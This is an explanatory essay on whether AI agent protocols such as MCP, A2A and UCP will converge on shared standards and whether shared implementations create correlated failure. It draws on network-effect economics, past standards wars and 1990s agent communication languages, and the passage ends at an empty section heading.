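# Will AI agent ecosystems converge on shared protocols, and does convergence create correlated failure?

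## What are agent protocols, and what would it mean for them to converge?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software, with limited human direction. It might search a company's files, book a flight, or hand part of its work to another agent. To do these things, it has to exchange messages with programs that other people wrote, so both sides need to agree beforehand on the format and meaning of the messages. A protocol is a set of rules that specifies both. For example, the web uses HTTP and email uses SMTP. Agent protocols are much newer. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024. Google launched the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another, in April 2025.

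If most agents come to use the same few protocols, agents from different companies will be able to work together, but they may also share weaknesses. The two questions are whether agents will settle on common protocols and whether those that do will tend to fail at the same time.

### The integration problem

If 50 shopping assistants each need a separate connection to 50 shops, programmers have to write 50 × 50 = 2,500 connections, a figure that *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) attributes to Google engineers. If everyone supports one common interface instead, programmers write one connection for each assistant and each shop, or 50 + 50 = 100 in total. Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for shopping by agent, in January 2026. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) gives the need for so many separate connections as the reason for building it.

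With *n* assistants and *m* shops the comparison is *n* × *m* against *n* + *m*, and the gap widens as either side grows. A 51st shop has to arrange 50 connections in the first world and one in the second. The same arithmetic applies to models and tools, where Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, describe MCP as a response to it. It applies to agents that delegate to each other, too. Companies in supply chain and finance kept having to write custom code for each pairing of agent frameworks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). (The foundation, AAIF for short, is a Linux Foundation body that has hosted MCP since December 2025 and A2A since August 2026.)

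The figure of 2,500 is an upper bound, since many of those pairs would never have connected. The arithmetic supports having few interfaces, but not necessarily just one. If all 100 parties supported three rival interfaces, they would have to write 300 pieces of software in total, which is three times the minimum but only about an eighth of 2,500.

### One task, followed through the stack

In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) use the example of a restaurant whose agent has to urgently order an ingredient, say flour.

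The agent first has to check the stock. The restaurant's inventory system sits behind an MCP *server*, a program that offers data or functions to agents. The application in which the agent runs is the *host*, and it opens one *client* for each server it connects to. The client sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that sets out the inputs the tool accepts. The host pools the tools from all its servers and shows them to the language model. The model picks one, and the client sends the call. Following the format in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, a query about flour would look like this:

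```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "stock_level",
    "arguments": { "ingredient": "flour" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The first line shows that MCP uses JSON-RPC, an older general-purpose format for calling functions on another machine. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `method` is the operation, here the use of a tool. The `name` identifies the tool, and `arguments` holds its inputs. The `_meta` block gives the version of MCP in use and any optional features the client supports, so the server can handle the request without a record of earlier ones. The server runs the query and sends back a result, typically a line of text such as "Flour: 4 kg", and the host passes the text to the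 model.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how a client requests a tool but leaves the choice of tool to the model, which chooses based on a description written by the server's developer. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular way of involving the user. Xiong and colleagues point out that it is easy to standardize how capabilities are exposed but not easy to standardize trust.

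Four kilograms of flour will not last the weekend, so the agent needs a supplier. It could treat the supplier's system as another tool, but finding flour at short notice may take hours, and the supplier may ask about substitutes. Google designed A2A for this kind of work, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) sets out the steps.

The supplier's agent publishes an *agent card*, a small file at a fixed address on the supplier's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses and message formats through which others can reach it, the protocol versions it accepts and the credentials it requires. The restaurant's agent reads the card, picks the first listed interface it can use, and sends its request. The supplier's agent can answer a simple question directly. For anything longer, it opens a *task*, which has an identifier and a state. The task begins as submitted and moves to working. It may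 pause if the supplier's agent needs more input or authorization, and it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The restaurant's agent can check on the task periodically, hold a connection open for updates, or provide a web address where the supplier's agent can send them. The supplier's agent returns the result, here a quote with a price and a delivery date, as an *artifact*.

The restaurant's agent never sees the supplier's tools, memory, model or plan. Ghumare treats this opacity as the whole difference between A2A and MCP. The supplier's agent may well call its own MCP servers to find the flour, and A2A has no rules about that. Companies like the arrangement because it lets them cooperate without showing their internals, but Xiong and colleagues point out that it also makes a failed delegated task harder to debug and liability harder to assign.

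When the restaurant pays, UCP structures the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) carries verifiable proof that the buyer authorized the purchase. In the demonstration Handa and Gupta walk through, a flower shop publishes a profile listing what agents can do there and which payment services it accepts. An agent asks to buy a bouquet of roses, and the shop's server returns a checkout session with an identifier, a price of $35 and a status showing the order is ready to complete. These messages can travel over MCP, A2A or an ordinary web interface, so "stack" is a slightly misleading word for protocols that can depend on one another in more than one order.

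Before the agents can do business, they need two other layers, discovery and identity. *Discovery* is how the restaurant's agent finds the supplier. A2A standardizes the card and its address but prescribes no global registry (a directory of agents or tools), so an organization may use a public catalog, a private registry or addresses entered by hand. *Identity* is how the supplier knows who is calling. Here agents mostly reuse web standards such as OAuth, a common method for granting one program limited access to another. Agent cards can also carry a digital signature, which lets a client check that nobody has altered the card but doesn't show that the agent is good at the tasks listed on it.

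That gives five layers: tools, agent to agent, discovery, identity and payment. Others divide the stack differently. The Agentic AI Foundation, for example, adds layers for a software project's instructions to agents, the environment in which an agent runs, and the gateways that control traffic. The five layers above are enough for asking about convergence because each requires programs built by strangers to use a shared convention.

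### Four things that agents can share

Two agents that both support MCP share its *specification*, the document that states the protocol's rules. They may have almost nothing else in common, or almost everything. They may share an *implementation*, a program that carries out those rules. Most developers use a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made code library, rather than write their own implementation. Both agents may also depend on the same *services*, such as a cloud company that hosts tool servers or a registry that lists them, and may run on the same underlying *model*.

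The MCP specification is written in English, and the maintainers of each SDK have to translate it into code, so a bug in one SDK need not exist in another. In a Model Context Protocol proposal on testing, the project's contributors acknowledged that two supposedly compliant SDKs sometimes disagree. The Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an August 2026 audit in which the official SDK for the programming language PHP passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Nearly all the failures concerned authorization, and the PHP maintainers had listed them in advance as known gaps. A month earlier, the project reported that the official SDK for Ruby, another programming language, passed every server and client test for the two 2025 versions of the specification that it implements.

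So agreement on a specification does not require shared code, but it tends to lead to it, because writing an implementation is tedious and a free one is available. Authorization takes up most of the time that implementers spend on integration, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, and developers are glad to leave that kind of work to a library. The same announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the four best-supported SDKs. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of developers is far smaller, but the figure does suggest heavy reliance on a few libraries.

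Similarly, once every tool server follows the same rules, one company can host other people's servers in bulk. Manufact, a start-up quoted in the announcement, already hosts thousands of them. Amazon and Cloudflare also offer hosting.

MCP does not dictate how an application uses a language model, and A2A hides an agent's model from the agents it communicates with. A restaurant that asks three suppliers' agents for independent quotes therefore cannot tell from the protocol whether all three use the same model.

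Agents can also share parts without sharing a protocol. MCP and A2A are separate specifications, but both can carry JSON-RPC messages over HTTP, and both use OAuth. Even two rival protocols could run in the same data center. The number of protocols therefore gives only a rough idea of how much agents have in common.

This matters because of correlated failure, which means failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose a town has ten bakeries, each with an agent that orders flour overnight and breaks down about one night a year. If the agents run on unrelated software, usually only one bakery at a time is without flour, and its customers can go to another. If all ten use the same release of the same SDK, and a bug in that release stops it on the last day of February, no bakery has flour on the first of March. Each agent still fails about one night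 a year, but now they all fail on the same night and the town has no bread the next morning. Engineers call the bug a *common cause*, a single fault or event that makes several systems fail. The bakeries would have been safer with ten different implementations of the same protocol, unless the mistake had been in the specification itself.

### How to tell whether protocols have converged

Agent protocols converge when most users in one layer of the stack move to the same protocol. Tools could settle on one standard while payment stays split among several, so it makes little sense to ask whether agent protocols as a whole have converged. Four measures are useful for judging convergence within a layer, but each can mislead when taken alone.

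The simplest measure of convergence is the number of live rival protocols. In the agent-to-agent layer, that number fell by one in August 2025, when IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A. But it can be hard to tell whether a protocol is live, because its website and repository can stay up long after people have stopped building on it.

Share of real traffic is a better measure, but it is much harder to get because the traffic is private. Companies publish substitutes such as downloads and endorsements. For instance, more than 150 organizations support A2A, but that count doesn't show how many tasks their agents delegate through it. Companies do occasionally release better numbers. Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, reported in the Model Context Protocol announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service. A few hundred such figures,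 broken down by protocol, would make it much easier to estimate each protocol's share of traffic.

Common governance means that one body decides how the protocols in a layer change. It is easy to see and fairly hard to fake. But a foundation can host two overlapping protocols for years without merging them, and companies can adopt a protocol that a single competitor controls.

The most demanding measure of convergence is whether independently built products work together when nobody has tested that particular pair. Two products can both support A2A and still fail this test because they use different versions. A2A clients are supposed to state their version in every request, and an agent treats a request with no version as 0.3, the older version. If a client that knows only 0.3 contacts an agent that accepts only 1.0, the agent returns an error, as Ghumare explains, and the agent's owner has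 to fix it by supporting both versions.

Conformance tests, which run an implementation through set scenarios and check its behavior against the specification, are the closest thing to a direct measure of whether products work together. The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) *SDK Tiers* requires an official software development kit (SDK) to pass 100% of the applicable required tests for the top tier and 80% for the second, with no minimum for the third. Those tests cover the SDKs, but finished products add their own code. Carleton (2026), who works on MCP testing at Anthropic, was due to present a hosted version in September that companies can run against the clients and servers they have deployed. Until many companies do so, a layer can have a single protocol, a single governing body and nearly all the traffic, and still contain many pairs of products that fail when they first try to connect.

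## Why do markets sometimes settle on one standard?

Economists explain convergence mainly by increasing returns, meaning that each adoption of a technology makes the next more attractive. Part of this comes from network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe several sources of these effects. A telephone is worth more when more people have one, and a popular computer attracts more software. In the American car market, buyers hesitated over foreign makes because few garages could repair them. Increasing returns also come from experience, since a technology with many users tends to get cheaper and more reliable.

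In all of these cases a small lead tends to grow, but it is hard to predict who will get it. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start." Marshall could not predict which firm that would be. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled how the good start comes about, and published the better-known version in 1989. The paper begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it, and which side wins may depend on something as minor as a dog running into the road.

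### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, are replacing an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. An adopter's payoff is the value it places on the technology itself, plus a fixed amount for each earlier adopter of that technology.

Suppose the preferred technology is worth 10, the other is worth 6, and each earlier adopter adds 1. If *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers who have already chosen each, the payoffs are:

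| | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 10 + *n*<sub>A</sub> | 6 + *n*<sub>B</sub> |
| Adopter who prefers B | 6 + *n*<sub>A</sub> | 10 + *n*<sub>B</sub> |

The first few adopters follow their own tastes. An adopter who prefers B will choose A only if 6 + *n*<sub>A</sub> is greater than 10 + *n*<sub>B</sub>, so A must lead by more than 4. At a lead of exactly 4, the payoffs are equal and the adopter chooses B. Once either standard leads by 5, everyone chooses it and its lead can only grow.

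Until then, each arrival moves A's lead, *d* = *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>, up or down by one with equal probability. This is a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets a dollar on each coin toss, and it stops at +5 or −5.

Let P(*d*) be the chance that A wins when its lead is *d*. The next arrival takes the lead to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability, so P(*d*) must be the average of P(*d* + 1) and P(*d* − 1). Only a straight line has that property at every point. It has to run from 0 at *d* = −5 to 1 at *d* = 5, which gives

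P(*d*) = (*d* + 5) / 10.

A has a 50% chance of becoming the standard from an even start and an 80% chance with a lead of 3. Let T(*d*) be the expected number of further adoptions before everyone chooses the same technology, where *d* is A's lead. T(*d*) is one more than the average of T(*d* − 1) and T(*d* + 1), and it is zero when either technology leads by 5, so T(*d*) = 25 − *d*². From an even start, it therefore takes 25 adoptions on average to settle which technology all later adopters choose, even if there are millions of them.

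These figures depend a little on how ties are broken. If adopters toss a coin when the payoffs are equal, as in the online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the contest takes about 20 adoptions and a technology with a lead of 3 has about an 85% chance of winning.

Without increasing returns, the market doesn't settle on one technology. If earlier adoptions don't make a technology more or less attractive, everyone follows their own preference and the market ends up split about evenly. With diminishing returns, a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive, so adopters turn to the other one. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders run out of good sites for dams.

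### Why quality and foresight do not settle it

Improving a technology raises its chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose engineers make A worth 2 more to everyone. Adopters who prefer B now switch to A once it leads by 3, while those who prefer A switch to B only once it leads by 7. From an even start, A takes the whole market 70% of the time and B takes it 30% of the time, even though A is worth an average of 10 across both kinds of adopter and B is worth 8.

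The worse technology can win even without randomness. Suppose all adopters are alike, and technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 in value with each adoption, while B starts at 6 and gains 2. The first adopter compares 10 with 6 and chooses A. The second compares 11 with 6 and does the same. Each adoption makes A more attractive, so B never gets a user. If everyone had chosen B, the sixth adopter would have received 16 instead of 15, and the difference would have kept growing. But the first adopter would have had to give up 4 so that later adopters could benefit.

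None of these adopters made a mistake, since Arthur assumes they know exactly what each technology offers when they choose. Knowing the future wouldn't change their choices either, because in this model a payoff depends only on the people who adopted earlier. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would win and calculate the odds, but could not say which one would win.

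With a communication standard, payoffs also depend on who adopts later, so adopters have to guess what others will choose. Arthur thought this would usually make the market less stable, since expectations "even if founded on very little, can become self-fulfilling". If the people who prefer standard B all expect standard A to win, they will choose A and cause it to win.

The further one technology pulls ahead, the larger the subsidy needed to change the outcome. A subsidy of just over 1 is enough to win back adopters who prefer B when A leads by 5, but it takes more than 16 when A leads by 20. A government can change the result cheaply if it acts early, but that is also when it knows least about which technology deserves help.

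### What the result depends on

Arthur deliberately kept the model simple and listed most of what it leaves out. In the model, adopters cannot wait to see which technology wins, because their old equipment has worn out. Each chooses only one technology, and no converter lets users of B reach users of A. Adopters also don't coordinate. If A led by 4 and ten adopters agreed to choose B, B would lead by 6 and win.

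The model also leaves out sponsors, which are companies that own a technology and will spend money to promote it. Suppose A leads by 3 adopters and a company owns B. To win over an adopter who prefers A, the company has to offer a discount of 8. The required discount falls by 1 with each adopter it wins, so the eighth needs a discount of only 1. After the eighth adopts, B leads by 5, the company has spent at most 36, and it never needs to offer a discount again. Chance matters much less when only one technology has a sponsor.

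Finally, the gains from adoption have to keep growing for long enough to outweigh individual preferences. If a technology gained nothing more after its third adopter, its popularity would add at most 3 to its value. Adopters value their preferred technology by 4 more than the other, so everyone would follow their own preference and both technologies would survive. Arthur accepts that both can share a market when the gains stop growing.

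### When do companies want compatibility?

In Katz and Shapiro's model, unlike Arthur's, firms decide whether their products work together. Each consumer buys at most one product and will pay more for it if they expect its network to be large. These expectations must turn out to be correct, but when products are incompatible, several different sets of expectations can be. For example, if consumers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and the seller does dominate.

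In this model, a firm can charge a constant, plus the value of its expected network to each user, minus the total number of units that all firms sell. Suppose the constant is 10, production costs nothing, and any network of 12 or more users is worth about 14 to each of them. A dominant firm then sells 12 units at a price of 10 + 14 − 12 = 12 and earns 144. A rival that nobody expects to attract users could charge only 10 + 0 − 12 = −2, so it stays out.

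If the two products are compatible, the firms share one network. Each sells 8 units at a price of 10 + 14 − 16 = 8 and earns 64. The number of users rises from 12 to 16, and each pays a third less. In the model, consumers' total benefit after paying is half the square of the number of users, so it rises from 72 to 128. Together, the two firms and the consumers gain 40, but the large firm loses 80.

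So large firms tend to resist compatibility and small ones tend to seek it. The outcome also depends on how firms become compatible. A joint standard needs everyone's consent, and here the large firm would refuse. Its rival couldn't pay it enough to agree, because the rival gains only 64, which is less than the large firm would lose. But the small firm can build an adapter alone. It would do so at any cost below 64, although society benefits only if the adapter costs less than 40. Katz and Shapiro therefore find that private firms can build too little compatibility or too much.

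This may help explain why AI companies have published their agent protocols openly. MCP had no established network of users to protect when Anthropic released it, and Anthropic would gain if other companies' tools worked with the protocol. The model gives less reason to expect openness from a company that already has most of the users.

### Switching too slowly and too readily

A market that has settled on a standard may later have to replace it. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines what happens when users can only switch gradually. The installed base, the users and equipment already committed to the old technology, puts the first users to switch at a disadvantage.

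Suppose ten companies use an old protocol, and each gains 1 for every other company it can reach, or 9 in total. A new protocol offers the same gain plus 3, so each company would get 12 if all ten switched. They move one at a time, and none can run both protocols. The first to move gives up 9 and receives 3. The second gives up 8 for 4, and the third gives up 7 for 5. The fourth breaks even, and each company after that gains immediately. If no company is willing to move at an immediate loss, all ten stay on the old protocol. Farrell and Saloner call this *excess inertia*.

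A year earlier, they had shown that inertia can also come from uncertainty. Two companies may both mildly prefer a new standard, and each would follow if the other moved, but neither is sure enough of the other's view to go first. Talking to each other can solve this if the companies want the same thing, which is one reason to have standards committees.

The opposite error is *excess momentum*, where the market switches to a new standard when it should have kept the old one. Newcomers may choose a new technology because it suits them slightly better, ignoring the users of the old one, who are left with fewer and fewer partners. Those users can lose more than the newcomers gain. *Inefficient Standard Adoption* (Clements, 2004) looks at successive generations of consumers and finds that both errors arise because each generation ignores how its choice helps or harms those before and after it.

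Companies can exploit these effects. If a company announces a product early, some buyers wait for it, so the old technology gains fewer users and the new one starts with more. In Farrell and Saloner's model, an announcement can lead users to adopt a technology that would otherwise have failed, even when adoption is bad for users as a whole. The owner of the old technology can respond by temporarily cutting its price until its installed base is too large for any entrant to overcome. It's hard to judge these tactics from the outside because either can also leave users better off.

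### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard is the best-known evidence for lock-in, where switching costs or network effects keep users on a technology even if a better one exists. Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keys in 1873 so the bars carrying the letters would come up from different directions and jam less often. As Arthur tells it, employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned on them and teachers taught them, until other manufacturers had to adopt the layout. The Dvorak keyboard appeared in 1932 with reports that it was 35% faster, but it never caught on.

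The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard famous among economists in a 1985 article. He gave three conditions for lock-in, reviewed in the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. The parts of a system have to fit together, as typists' skills have to fit their machines. Costs have to fall as more people use the same system. And the investment, in this case typists' training, has to be hard to undo. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardize too early.

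Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the rival Dvorak keyboard. A wartime US Navy study that favored the Dvorak keyboard may have involved August Dvorak, who held its patent and was then a naval officer. In a 1956 government test, typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When both they and typists who had stayed with QWERTY trained further, the QWERTY typists improved faster.

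Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that economists were using the term "path dependence" for three different situations. Sometimes history decides the outcome but does no harm, as with the side of the road on which people drive. Sometimes people regret a choice later, although nobody could have known better when they made it. Only the third situation shows that the market failed, because people know about a better option and would gain more from switching than it would cost, but they stay where they are. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this remediable kind rare, because anyone who can organize the switch stands to profit from it.

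That argument is strong for typewriters. An employer who believed Dvorak typists were 35% faster could have retrained its own staff without waiting for any other company. The argument is weaker for communication protocols, since a company that retrains its own programmers still cannot make its suppliers switch. Spulber replies in *Unlocking Technology* that users do coordinate, that firms connect their networks when it is efficient, and that lock-in is therefore rare. But Spulber also thinks network effects are confined, at most, to information and communications technology and some electronics, and agent protocols fall within that area.

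Arthur's model predicts that one technology will win and only allows that the winner may be the worse one, so losing QWERTY as an example does not refute it. But the loss does mean that visible faults in a popular standard are poor evidence of lock-in. To prove that agents are stuck with a bad protocol, a critic would need to show that a better one is available and that the benefits of switching exceed the costs.

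### How well do agent protocols fit?

Common tools bring large gains, as the example of the shops and shopping assistants showed. Tools and agents also increase demand for each other, as software and computers do. Developers write tool servers for the protocol that most agents support, and agent builders support the protocol with the most tools. Libraries and tests improve as more people use them, which is the kind of learning Arthur described. The specifications are open to everyone, as the model assumes.

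Other features fit less well. The specifications and main SDKs are free, so a sponsor cannot win users by cutting the price. But it can pay engineers to write libraries, or build its protocol into products people already use. Both are subsidies, and large technology companies can afford a lot of them. The early adoption of an agent protocol may therefore depend more on which companies back it, and less on chance, than in Arthur's model, where adopters arrive at random.

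The most important difference is that software can support two protocols at once, while Arthur's adopters and Katz and Shapiro's consumers have to pick one. In the example with A and B, suppose an adopter can support both for an extra cost *c* and gains 1 for every earlier adopter it couldn't otherwise reach. After 25 adoptions, the split might be 15 to 10. If *c* is 4, the next adopter gains 10 by adding the smaller technology at a cost of 4, so it supports both, and the smaller one survives. If *c* is 30, no one adds the smaller technology, and it gets no new users. Lock-in of the kind Arthur describes requires the cost of a second protocol to exceed the value of the partners it brings.

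Supporting a second agent protocol often seems to take little work. UCP and A2A already allow more than one way of carrying messages. But each additional protocol also brings more authorization code to build, test and keep secure, which is harder than writing the messages. The extra work is probably small for a tool that looks up the weather and considerably larger for one that moves money, so lock-in is more likely where the stakes are higher.

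When supporting two protocols is cheap, companies can also leave an old one more easily. In the example of the ten companies, the first to move lost 6 because it gave up all its partners. If it adds the new protocol without dropping the old one, it keeps those partners and pays only the cost of running both. The companies can then move in any order, though each must keep paying that cost until its last partner has moved.

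## What do earlier contests over standards suggest?

Economic models explain how a market can settle on one standard, but they don't show how often real markets do. Six earlier contests give some idea.

| Contest | Sponsors | Length | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP v. OSI (connecting computer networks) | US defense researchers v. international standards bodies and governments | About 1983–1994 | Free, working software | One standard |
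| VHS v. Betamax (home video) | JVC v. Sony | 1975–1988 | Wide licensing, longer tapes, more films | One standard |
| SOAP v. REST (programs using each other's services over the web) | Microsoft, IBM and others v. nobody in particular | About 2000–2010 | Ease of use | Coexistence, with REST far more common |
| XMPP v. private systems (instant messaging) | Volunteers and later Google v. the large services | 1999–2013 | Large services kept their users to themselves | Fragmentation |
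| USB-C v. Lightning (charging phones) | An industry group v. Apple | 2014–2024 | Adoption by most manufacturers, then EU law | One connector with varying capabilities |
| KQML and FIPA ACL (communication between agents) | A US defense program; telecom and electronics companies | About 1990–2005 | Too little demand | Neither gained wide use |

*The art of standards wars* (Shapiro and Varian, 1999) defines a standards war as a fight between incompatible technologies to dominate a market. *Standards wars* (Varian, 1998) sorts these fights by whether each rival is compatible with the technology already in use. It calls the fight "rival evolutions" if both are compatible, "rival revolutions" if neither is, and "evolution versus revolution" if only one is. It also discusses preemption, which means building a lead before the rival is ready, and expectations management, which means persuading buyers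 that your side will win.

### Video, networks and web services

VHS and Betamax fit this framework best. They were rival revolutions, since nothing people already owned could play either cassette. Sony had the chance to preempt VHS, because Betamax reached shops about a year earlier. But the first VHS cassettes held two hours of video, twice as much as the first Betamax cassettes. JVC also licensed VHS to manufacturers across the industry, which pushed prices down. By 1987 VHS had 90% of the American market, according to the blog essay *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, and Sony started making VHS players the next year.

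Betamax shipped before VHS, and Apple's Lightning connector came out two years before USB-C, but both lost. These cases contradict the essay's claim that the winner is the technology that ships first and gains adoption before anyone can catch up. The second part of that claim is close to a definition of winning, so it explains little about why a technology wins.

In the contest over network standards, TCP/IP, the set of protocols that carries internet traffic, competed with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the official alternative from the International Organization for Standardization. Many universities and laboratories were already using TCP/IP by the late 1980s, but OSI had a more rigorous design and much stronger political support. In August 1988 the US Commerce Department published a rule requiring federal agencies to buy OSI products, with enforcement from 1990, and European governments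 adopted similar policies. But TCP/IP came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system while committees were still working on OSI, and by 1994 TCP/IP had clearly won.

Governments had managed expectations about as well as anyone can, but the standard they backed still lost. Expectations can be self-fulfilling when buyers can choose between two working products, but they matter much less when one product is hard to obtain and the other is already in use nearby.

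SOAP and REST were rival evolutions, since both worked over the existing web. SOAP wraps each request in a structured envelope, and a family of add-on specifications known as WS-* covers needs such as security and reliable delivery. REST, which is more a design style than a protocol, gives each item, such as an order, its own web address and uses the web's ordinary commands to read or change it. A programmer could try a simple REST service by typing an address into a browser, while SOAP usually required special tools. Amazon offered both in the early 2000s, and most developers chose REST. SOAP survived in banks and government departments, where its extra features were sometimes worth the added complexity.

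REST became popular partly because it specifies so little. It doesn't define what an order contains or what its fields are called, so each company's interface is different. MCP and UCP are attempts to agree on some of what REST left out.

### Messaging and chargers

Instant messaging doesn't fit the framework well, because the large services mostly didn't want a common standard and so weren't fighting over which one to use. In 1999 Microsoft released a messaging program that could also reach users of AOL, then the largest service in the United States. AOL repeatedly changed its system to block the program until Microsoft gave up. Microsoft's program was the kind of adapter that a small firm can build alone in Katz and Shapiro's model. The model assumes the adapter keeps working, but a large firm that controls its own servers can break it.

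Volunteers started an open alternative, Jabber, the same year, and the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted it as XMPP in 2004. Google, a newcomer to messaging, used XMPP for Google Talk in 2005 and soon let its users exchange messages with people on other XMPP services. In 2013 it introduced a replacement, Hangouts, that dropped this connection. WhatsApp built its service on a modified XMPP but didn't connect it to any others, so basing services on the same protocol didn't guarantee that their users could message each other. Installing several apps was easy for users, which removed much of the pressure for a common standard.

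Phone chargers started out in a similar position, with Apple as the large company that had reason to hold out. Most other manufacturers had moved to USB-C by the time the EU began requiring it for new phones on December 28, 2024, and Apple switched the iPhone in 2023. The rule was easy to enforce because an inspector can see which socket a phone has. But a USB-C cable may carry 5 watts or 240, and transfer data at the speed of USB 2.0 or the much faster USB4, so two devices with the same plug can still fail to do what their owner expects when connected.

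### The first agent languages

Researchers and companies worked on shared protocols for software agents in the 1990s. Around 1990, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency started a program to help software systems share knowledge. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes one result, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). A group of companies then set up the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) in 1996 to write interoperability standards. Its first president, Leonardo Chiariglione, had led the group behind the MPEG video standards, according to *The First Twenty Years of Agent-Based Software Development with JADE* (Bergenti, Caire and colleagues, 2020). FIPA began publishing specifications in 1997, including its Agent Communication Language (FIPA ACL).

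Both languages come from speech-act theory, a branch of philosophy that starts from the observation that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise. Each message therefore begins with the act it performs. Here is roughly how the restaurant's agent would have ordered its flour in FIPA ACL:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name restaurant)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name supplier))
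  :content "((action (agent-identifier :name supplier)
              (deliver flour 50)))"
  :ontology bakery-supplies
  :language fipa-sl
  :reply-with order567)
```

The act is `request`, and `:content` holds what the restaurant wants done, written in the logical language given in `:language`. The `:ontology` is a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as "deliver" and "flour", and ought to settle whether 50 means kilograms or sacks. The supplier's agent can reply with `agree`, `refuse`, or `propose`, which offers delivery on certain conditions, such as a price. Later it can `inform` the restaurant that the flour has left the warehouse.

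FIPA's final standard (2002) defined 22 communicative acts. To comply, an agent had to support only `not-understood`, which reports that it did not understand a message. Two compliant agents might therefore have had no other act in common.

### Messages defined by beliefs

FIPA wanted each act to have an exact meaning, so it defined the acts by what the sender believes and intends. Suppose agent *i* informs agent *j* of a statement φ, say that flour is in stock. The definition has two parts:

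- Precondition: B<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub>φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub>φ)
- Intended effect: B<sub>j</sub>φ

B<sub>i</sub>φ means that *i* believes φ. Bif<sub>j</sub>φ means that *j* already believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif<sub>j</sub>φ means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. So an agent may inform another of a statement only if it believes the statement and doesn't think the other already has a view on it. The effect is what the sender hopes for, but the receiver may not trust the sender and doesn't have to change its beliefs.

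This rule is stricter than those of ordinary speech. If the restaurant and the supplier have agreed on $30, the supplier breaks the rule by repeating the price to close the deal, because it believes the restaurant already knows the price. The supplier can't use FIPA's `confirm` instead, because the sender of a `confirm` must believe the receiver is uncertain.

KQML's nearest equivalent to `inform` is `tell`. Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* defines `tell` so that an agent may use it only if it knows the other agent wants the information. The two languages have nearly identical syntax, but *Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) concluded that their different definitions ruled out an exact translation between them. A converter could get the syntax of every message right and still change what the sender had officially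 committed itself to.

### Why nobody could check conformance

A tester can read an agent's messages but not its beliefs. Suppose a supplier's agent reports that flour is in stock when the warehouse is empty. The agent has broken the standard if it is lying, but not if it is relying on an out-of-date database, and the tester sees the same message either way.

Inspecting the program may not settle the matter either. Most programs have no part labeled "beliefs", and it is unclear whether a stock count saved yesterday should qualify as one. Researchers defined the acts in logics that were often impractical to compute, so Labrou and colleagues expected programmers to rely on their own intuitive understanding of words like "inform". FIPA's standard did not cover situations in which an agent might have reason to be insincere, which is a large omission because the standard includes acts for negotiating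 prices.

Wooldridge, in *Verifying That Agents Implement a Communication Language*, designed a language whose meaning could realistically be verified against a program. But verification still requires the program, which a supplier has little reason to give a customer. Other researchers suggested defining messages by public commitments. If the supplier proposes $30 and the restaurant accepts, the supplier is committed to charging $30, and the record of messages and payments will show whether it did.

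Today's protocols avoid the problem because they don't refer to agents' beliefs, so MCP's conformance tests can rely on observable behavior. But a valid message can still be misunderstood. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues examined 18 recent protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) and found good support for delivering and structuring messages but little for clarifying or verifying what they mean. If one agent asks another to book a flight to Springfield, the protocols generally don't require the second agent to ask which Springfield.

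### Why a finished standard gained little use

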